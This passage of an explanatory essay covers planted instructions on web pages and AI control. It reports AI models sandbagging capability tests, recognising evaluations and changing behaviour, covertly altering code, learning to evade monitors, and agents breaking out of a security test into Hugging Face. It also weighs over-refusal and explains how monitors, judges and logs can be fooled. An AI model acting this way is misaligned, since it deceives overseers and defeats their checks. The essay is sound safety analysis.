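Rates for particular kinds of site are more useful. Khodayari and colleagues found fewer planted instructions on the 10,000 most popular websites, and a sharp increase beyond the top 100,000. Rates were elevated for job listings, shopping and web hosting, even on some popular sites, and relatively low for banking and air travel. A developer could start from figures like these and raise the estimated risk when a page contains a request for money or when few other pages cover the subject.

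Even a good estimate can go out of date, because attackers respond to what agents do. Google points out that attackers weigh costs against benefits. Agents used to be poor targets because they were unreliable at carrying out malicious actions. They are now more capable, and automation is making attacks cheaper.

A simple calculation shows how the number of attacks depends on the agents' own behaviour. Suppose an attack costs C to set up, N agents read the page, and the attacker gains G from each agent that doesn't check it. If a share v of the agents check, the attacker's profit is

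N × G × (1 − v) − C

If an attack costs $1,000 to set up, reaches 2,000 agents and gains $5 from each one that doesn't check, the attacker makes $9,000 when no agents check and breaks even when 90 percent do. If each victim is worth $500 instead, the attack remains profitable until 99.9 percent of agents check. So a developer who gives agents larger budgets should expect more attacks as well as larger losses from each one.

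By the same calculation, a low rate of attacks doesn't show that checks are unnecessary. The rate may be low because most agents check, or because few agents can yet spend money. If developers drop their checks in response, attacks become profitable again. A developer who waits for the measured rate to rise may learn of the change only after attacks have harmed people.

### What suspicion costs

An agent that distrusts too much will reject useful pages. Khodayari and colleagues found 20,350 pages in Common Crawl that contained one of their warning phrases, but only 9,676 of these had a real planted instruction. The others included tutorials and news articles about such attacks. An agent that refused to read any page with a warning phrase would have rejected more honest pages than hostile ones. If a user had asked it how to defend against planted instructions, it would have missed many of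 the best sources.

Suspicion can also leave questions unanswered. In the test of an evolving attack described earlier, warning DeepSeek-V3.2 about the attack made it refuse more questions but did not increase the number it answered correctly. A user who gets too many refusals may go back to searching without the agent's protections.

Some evidence indicates that agents are suspicious of the wrong claims. In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues described earlier, agents rejected true claims about twice as often when the wording was cautious as when it was confident. The whole difference comes from two of the five models, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, which each rejected 26.7 percent of the cautious claims and 6.7 percent of the confident ones. Qwen2.5-72B rejected slightly more of the confident claims. Judging from the percentages, each model was probably tested on about 15 true claims. If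 so, the 20-point gap is only three claims, which is too few to support a general rule.

The experiment also varied the wording of the claims, not how suspicious the agents were, so it can't show that a more suspicious agent would reject more true claims. But it gives developers a reason to test for this, because careful medical and scientific writing is full of cautious wording.

Protective measures can also make an agent slower or less reliable. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize pages that contained planted instructions, and gave them each page in several forms:

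| Form of the page | Model obeyed the instruction | Run failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Full HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the page as a browser renders it | 1.1% | 3.5% |

Plain text removes the signs that an author hid an instruction from human readers. HTML keeps those signs, but it was often too long for a model to process, so some of its apparent safety came from runs that produced no summary. The snapshot gave about the same protection with far fewer failures. A developer who measures only successful attacks would miss this difference and could easily choose HTML.

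Recognizing an attack doesn't guarantee that an agent will resist it, either. In six runs, a model identified the planted instruction as malicious and still obeyed it.

Checks by people also have drawbacks. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and each request takes 30 seconds, the user spends 100 minutes a day answering. Most users would soon start approving requests without reading them, and would then be less likely to notice one that needed careful review.

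### Suspicion everywhere, or only where it matters

One view is that an agent should treat everything from outside as hostile. Khodayari and colleagues cite similar advice from OWASP, which publishes security guidance. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on", because attacks keep changing.

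The case for this position is that developers can't reliably tell which sources are safe. They had good reason to trust LiteLLM, a component that dozens of agent frameworks use to connect to language models, until attackers put a backdoor into it in March 2026. The backdoored version was available for three hours and was downloaded nearly 47,000 times, according to Help Net Security.

Attackers can also target exceptions. Help Net Security describes a flaw in Cursor, a coding tool that can run certain commands without asking the user. An attacker who tampered with the tool's environment could make those approved commands do something harmful. The list of exceptions made the attack easier by removing the review that might have stopped it.

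The opposing position is to reserve the strongest precautions for actions that could do serious harm, and to design the rest of the system for ordinary error. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" is a practical version. It allows an agent to do any two of three things without human approval: access private data, read untrusted content, and communicate with the outside world. An agent that does all three needs a person involved. Sewani similarly considers a browser assistant low-risk if it can only summarize pages, but a much more serious target if it can send emails or make payments.

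This position makes better use of people's attention, and it fits the evidence that most pages are not attacks. But a developer can misjudge which actions are serious. The Rule of Two would let an agent read the web and tell a patient what dose to take without approval, because the agent needs no private data and contacts nobody but the patient. Yet a false page could lead to an overdose. Harm can also start with a step that looked minor. If an agent saves a payee's details during routine research and uses them a week later, a check on the payment has to cover where those details came from.

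Developers can resolve much of the disagreement by treating a page's instructions and its factual claims differently. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99 percent of planted instructions tried to replace the agent's task. Users hardly ever want a web page to do that, so an agent can refuse such instructions on every page and rarely lose anything the user wanted. The second position is more sensible for facts, which are the reason the agent searches. For example, the agent can accept an ordinary health site's explanation of what a drug does, but confirm the dose with the regulator before it orders any tablets.

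Users want agents to follow some of the instructions on web pages. A coding agent has to carry out the installation steps in a library's documentation, and the fake Python library exploited this by presenting a payment as one of those steps. An agent can still follow documentation safely if its authority to spend money comes only from the user. It could then learn from the page that a licence costs $3, but it would need the user's permission to buy it.

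## Does the same distinction apply to AI models that may be untrustworthy?

An agent relies on web pages, and its user and developer rely on the model inside the agent. That model can mislead them by making mistakes or by producing whatever output serves an aim of its own. The distinction between noisy and adversarial sources is therefore also useful for planning safeguards against untrustworthy models, but a model differs from a website in ways that change how well each safeguard works.

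### Planning for a model that works against its overseers

A model is misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. Most work on misalignment tries to train models that don't behave this way. AI control starts from the possibility that this training has failed. Developers set up limits, checks and monitoring that would hold even if the model worked against its overseers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a broad review of the research, describes the field as nascent.

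Companies have begun to plan this way. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so while still training and testing a model, it depends heavily on security and on sandboxes, which restrict what the model can reach.

Developers set out their reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for desirable outputs) continues. It treats full safety cases as a goal it is still working toward.

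Anthropic released a pilot version of such an argument in October 2025 and judged the risk from its models very low but not fully negligible. Its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 covered what the company calls sabotage risk, meaning harmful actions by the model itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. In it, Anthropic made separate arguments that the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals and that it could not have undermined the assessment. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, checked an unredacted copy. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clearly represented, though METR wanted more analysis in places.

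The second claim matters because the parts of a safety case can fail together. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a model has harmful aims, and a 10 percent chance that the safeguards would fail if it does. The chance of both is 0.5 percent. But the developer's 10 percent estimate is based partly on tests of the model's abilities, and a model with harmful aims might deliberately do badly on those tests, which researchers call sandbagging. If the safeguards would really fail 60 percent of the time against such a model, the chance of both is 3 percent, six times the estimate. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic considered whether sandbagging could distort its picture of its models' abilities.

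### What "trusted" and "untrusted" mean

In AI control, developers call a model trusted if they judge it unlikely to work against its overseers, and untrusted if they can't rule this out. The trusted model is often the weaker one, because developers doubt that it is capable of scheming, which means pursuing a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate. A highly capable model is untrusted if nobody knows its aims.

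A developer treats a trusted model as a noisy source and an untrusted model as an adversarial one, regardless of how accurate either is. A trusted model may often be wrong, but its errors don't depend on how its overseers decide or what would harm them, so the developer can plan around its average error rate. An untrusted model may be perfectly honest, but the developer still plans for the worst output it could produce.

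Suppose a hospital wants a model to review changes to its dosing software, and one change contains a dangerous fault. A trusted model misses 15 percent of faults. An untrusted one has missed only 2 percent in the past. If the untrusted model has no harmful aim, it is much the better reviewer. If it wants this fault to survive, it can approve the change and review everything else impeccably, so its record would still look excellent. With h as the chance that it has such an aim, the chance that it misses the fault is

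0.02 × (1 − h) + h

This passes 15 percent when h is about 13 percent, so a hospital that had to choose one reviewer should pick the untrusted model unless it thought a harmful aim fairly likely. Developers can use the label "untrusted" to decide what to guard against, but the label alone doesn't settle which model to use.

The comparison between trusted models and noisy sources also has a limit, because a trusted model's errors are accidental only while nobody hostile chooses what it reads. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes an opponent that researchers built for KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any person. The opponent took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, yet it won 97 percent of their games. KataGo's mistakes were not deliberate, and it rarely loses to ordinary players, but the opponent had learned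 to find positions that KataGo misjudged. Similarly, if an untrusted model writes the text that a trusted model checks, the trusted model's average error rate on ordinary text is a poor guide to how often it will be fooled.

### Copies of one model can't outvote a shared aim

Christiano's voting scheme, described earlier, cuts a 1 percent failure rate to about 0.03 percent by having three agents vote. It works because two agents seldom fail at the same time. But copies of one model share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. If training has given the model a harmful aim, every copy has it, and there is no sound majority to outvote the bad copies.

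Let h again be the chance that the weights contain a harmful aim, and let ε be the chance that a copy fails for some unrelated reason. Treating a harmful aim as certain failure, the risks are

one copy: h + (1 − h)ε

three copies: h + (1 − h)(3ε² − 2ε³)

If h and ε are both 1 percent, voting lowers the risk from 1.99 to 1.03 percent. It removes nearly all the accidental failures but none of the shared risk, so even a hundred copies would leave a risk of 1 percent.

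Web pages are better suited to a vote than copies of a model, because the pages have many authors, some of whom are rivals. Copies of a model are more like the many false identities in a Sybil attack, except that the developer knows they are all one participant and can count them as one.

A vote among models from different companies is more reliable, because a harmful aim in one may be absent from the others. The models may still share weaknesses if they learned from much of the same text. Bengio and colleagues note that agents built on the same base model, or using the same tools, may fail in correlated ways, although evidence from systems in use is limited. Models could also cooperate against their overseers. Anthropic lists limited opportunity for such collusion among the points in its February Risk Report. Mixing companies also helps little if one model is far more capable than the rest,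 since Christiano's scheme needs voters of roughly equal ability.

### When a model recognizes a test

People who test a model assume that it will behave the same way in use. That assumption fails if the model can tell a test from real use and adjusts its behaviour. Researchers use the term situational awareness for a model's ability to use information about itself or its circumstances, including signs that it is being tested.

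Bengio and colleagues quote reasoning that OpenAI's o3 model wrote during one evaluation. The testers had given it unrealistic tasks to see whether it would falsely mark them as complete. The model wrote that the tasks made no sense and that this was possibly "a clue for a policy test". Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate at which a model recognised tests rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent over one experimental training run.

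How much this weakens a test depends on which tests the model recognizes. If a model does no harm in 3,000 tests, then by the rule given earlier its rate of harm is at most about 0.1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Suppose it recognized 20.6 percent of the tests and would have behaved well in those whatever its aims. The developer has to discard them, which leaves about 2,380 tests and raises the limit to 0.13 percent. This small correction assumes that the recognized tests are a random sample. But tests of the most dangerous behaviour may be the easiest to recognize, because a developer can't offer a model a real chance to cause a disaster. If the model recognizes all of those, then even if four fifths of the other tests remain valid, the clean result is no evidence about dangerous behaviour.

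Recognising a test does no damage if the model would behave the same way regardless, but there is experimental evidence that behaviour can change. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after learning that a high score would restrict their use. A website can similarly show an archive one page and AI agents another, but its owner has to build that in, whereas a capable model may be able to change its behaviour without anyone planning it.

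Developers can at least measure how often models recognize tests. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines from September 2026 in which OpenAI proposed tracking this, with thresholds that would block a model. Realistic tests also help, as does watching the model in ordinary use, where it has no test to recognize.

### Checks and limits the model can't reach

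A proof checker or a pharmacist's fixed maximum dose works as well on an untrusted model's output as on a colleague's, whatever the model's aims, as long as the model can't alter the check.

Most useful work has no such check, so developers often use another model as the judge. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, this is riskier when the model under review is more capable, when it has more information about the judge, and above all when it is rewarded for the judge's approval. Training on the judge's scores pushes the model toward anything that earns a high score, including answers the judge scores highly by mistake. A judge that the developer uses only once, as a final check, is much harder to exploit because the model can't learn by trial and error. By contrast, an attacker on the web can often keep publishing pages until one works.

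A model has two compensating advantages over a hostile web author. Someone who writes a false drug page has to guess what an agent will ask and hope that it opens the page. The model already has the whole task, often with the user's files, and can tell a routine request from one where an error would be costly. It can also take actions. In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the threat as a model that uses its access within an organization to exploit, manipulate or tamper with that organization's systems or decisions, for example by altering safety research results.

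Containment designed for web pages may therefore be too weak for a model. Someone who writes a false page can persuade an agent to spend money, but usually can't change the software that enforces the agent's $100 limit. A coding model might maintain that software, in which case the limit holds only if someone else controls changes to it. Logs need similar protection, because a developer checking what a model did has to be sure the model didn't edit them. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines recommend write-once storage for this reason, along with live monitoring that can pause a run automatically.

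Even a limit designed for capable models can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have stayed inside a security test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It now monitors all internal uses in which models have tools, and it considers training frontier models without live internet access a responsible practice. It also has its strongest models try to break out of the system so that it can find the gaps before another model does.

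Cutting a model off from the internet is easier during training than afterwards, when an agent that books flights, for example, has to reach the airline. OpenAI therefore relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, and gives more weight to alignment and to controls in the surrounding system as a model gains wider access. As a result, developers depend most on a model's good intentions when it is able to do the most.

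### What a developer can do to a model

If a website misleads an agent, the agent's developer can block the site or stop trusting it but can't correct it, whereas a model's developer can change the model.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from July of that year. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, the company saw failures that its existing tests had missed, and it paused access. It built new tests from those failures, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. What it learned from a few users applied to every copy of the model because all copies had the same weights, whereas someone who uncovers one fraudulent website learns much less about the next.

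Another advantage is that developers can rerun a model. They can give it the same task a hundred times, then change one detail, such as whether a supervisor seems to be watching, and see whether its behaviour changes. A web author, by contrast, may have edited the page by the time anyone looks again. Developers can also look inside a model for signs of deception, although Bengio and colleagues report that current methods for this are not robust or reliable.

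Retraining carries a risk of its own. A developer who keeps training a model until it passes a test may end up with one that is better at passing. Suppose a test catches a harmful aim 90 percent of the time, and the developer retrains after every failure. If retraining removes the aim, the model is now safe. If it only changes how the aim shows, so that each version has a fresh 10 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is

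1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65 percent

The developer would then release a model with the same aim as the first. This concern is realistic because Bengio and colleagues report that penalizing models for evading oversight can teach them to produce outputs that escape monitoring instead. Keeping some tests out of training helps, because the model hasn't had a chance to adapt to them. This protection weakens if the developer keeps using those tests to choose which version to keep.

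### A goal nobody intended

Hostile web authors clearly exist, since security companies have found their pages and, in one case, a wallet for the payments. A model's aims are much harder to establish. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues documented models that covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence later outcomes, but only in simulations the researchers had set up. Such results show what a model can do in a given situation, but researchers have to infer why it did so and whether it would do the same in ordinary use.

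Even a real incident may not show whether an AI agent made an honest error or deliberately deceived people. The Decoder reported that METR has called for independent investigations of such cases, which would examine whether an agent actively deceived people, whether copies of it colluded, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour.

Many failures probably involve neither simple error nor an intention to deceive. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways in which a model can acquire a goal nobody intended. In goal misspecification, developers reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that they were correct, without making them more accurate. In goal misgeneralization, a model learns the wrong goal from good examples. Researchers trained a video game agent to collect a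 coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

These two failures call for different precautions. The coin-seeking agent's error does not depend on anyone's checks, so a tester who moves the coin will see it every time and can measure how often it matters, much as with a noisy source. The persuasive model's errors depend on what its evaluators accept. If the evaluators become stricter about one kind of mistake, further training favours the mistakes they still miss. The model behaves like an incentive-shaped source that keeps adapting to its readers, and an average error rate measured by those same evaluators will be too low.

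The break-in at Hugging Face also seems to belong in this middle ground. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the attack seemed mainly meant to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

A developer choosing safeguards needs to know whether a model's output responds to the checks on it, which matters more than whether the model means to deceive anyone. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that the "adversary" in training may be a fairly stupid optimization process. This process has no intentions, but it can find the flaws in a judge because training reinforces any behavior that exploits them to raise the score.

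### When a page turns a well-meaning model

A trusted model can also carry out an outsider's aims if it obeys planted instructions. Its actions can then be as harmful as those of a model that intends harm, even though it has no such intent itself.

Developers who call a model trusted have therefore judged only the model, not what it reads. Suppose a company uses a weak, trusted model to approve payments and lets it read invoices from anyone. A fraudster who can get instructions or false details into an invoice may control which payments the model approves. The company would need the precautions it uses for an untrusted model, even though nobody suspects the model itself.

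Containment, such as a $100 limit on payments to strangers, works whether the model has a harmful aim or a page has tricked it, but the repairs differ. If a page's instructions caused the payment, the developer should look at how the agent separates instructions from data, and changing the model's aims would achieve nothing. Blocking the page doesn't remove a harmful aim that the model already has. To help tell the two cases apart, the developer can remove the page and run the same task again as often as necessary.

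### A precaution or an accusation?

One objection is that nobody should treat a model as an adversary without evidence that it is one. Hostile web pages are well documented, while much of the evidence about models comes from contrived experiments. Experts also disagree about the larger danger. Bengio and colleagues report that some think it implausible that AI systems will ever escape human control, either because they won't develop the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. When the review appeared in February 2026, models did not consistently show the relevant abilities in ordinary use. The later Hugging Face incident weakens that point, but an agent that breaks into a company to learn about a scorer is not necessarily scheming against its overseers.

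The usual reply is that the assumption is a precaution, not a judgment about the model. A bank that requires two signatures for large transfers isn't accusing its clerks of theft. It requires them because it can't see the clerks' intentions and one dishonest clerk would be expensive. In 2025, several AI developers applied stronger safeguards to new models without claiming that the models were dangerous, because they couldn't rule out that the models had crossed a threshold of dangerous ability.

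The reply faces a difficulty because that precedent concerns abilities, which are easier to test than aims. A model that hides a harmful aim perfectly will behave the same in every test as a model that has none. If good behaviour can never count as evidence, the precaution can never end. Developers have mostly avoided this problem by also arguing that their models' abilities are limited. Anthropic's February Risk Report claimed, among other things, that its models had limited ability to reason in hidden ways and to carry out long tasks. Developers can label a weak model "trusted" on those grounds without having to determine its aims.

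The argument that models couldn't act on harmful aims grows weaker as models improve. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second risk report, Anthropic later raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The new rating doesn't establish that any model has harmful aims, but it makes that possibility harder to dismiss by saying that models couldn't act on such aims.

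The strength of the reply depends on what a developer must give up to take the precaution. The rule for checking web pages applies here too, although nobody has measured the chance that a model is hostile. Write-once logs and a cap on payments have few drawbacks and also limit the damage from ordinary mistakes and hostile pages, so a developer can justify them without settling the argument about intent. The objection is much stronger when the precaution means giving up a better model. The hospital choosing a reviewer would expect to miss more dangerous faults with the less accurate model, unless it thought the more accurate one was fairly likely to have a harmful aim. It would do better to use the more accurate reviewer and keep the fixed limit on doses, which neither model can change.
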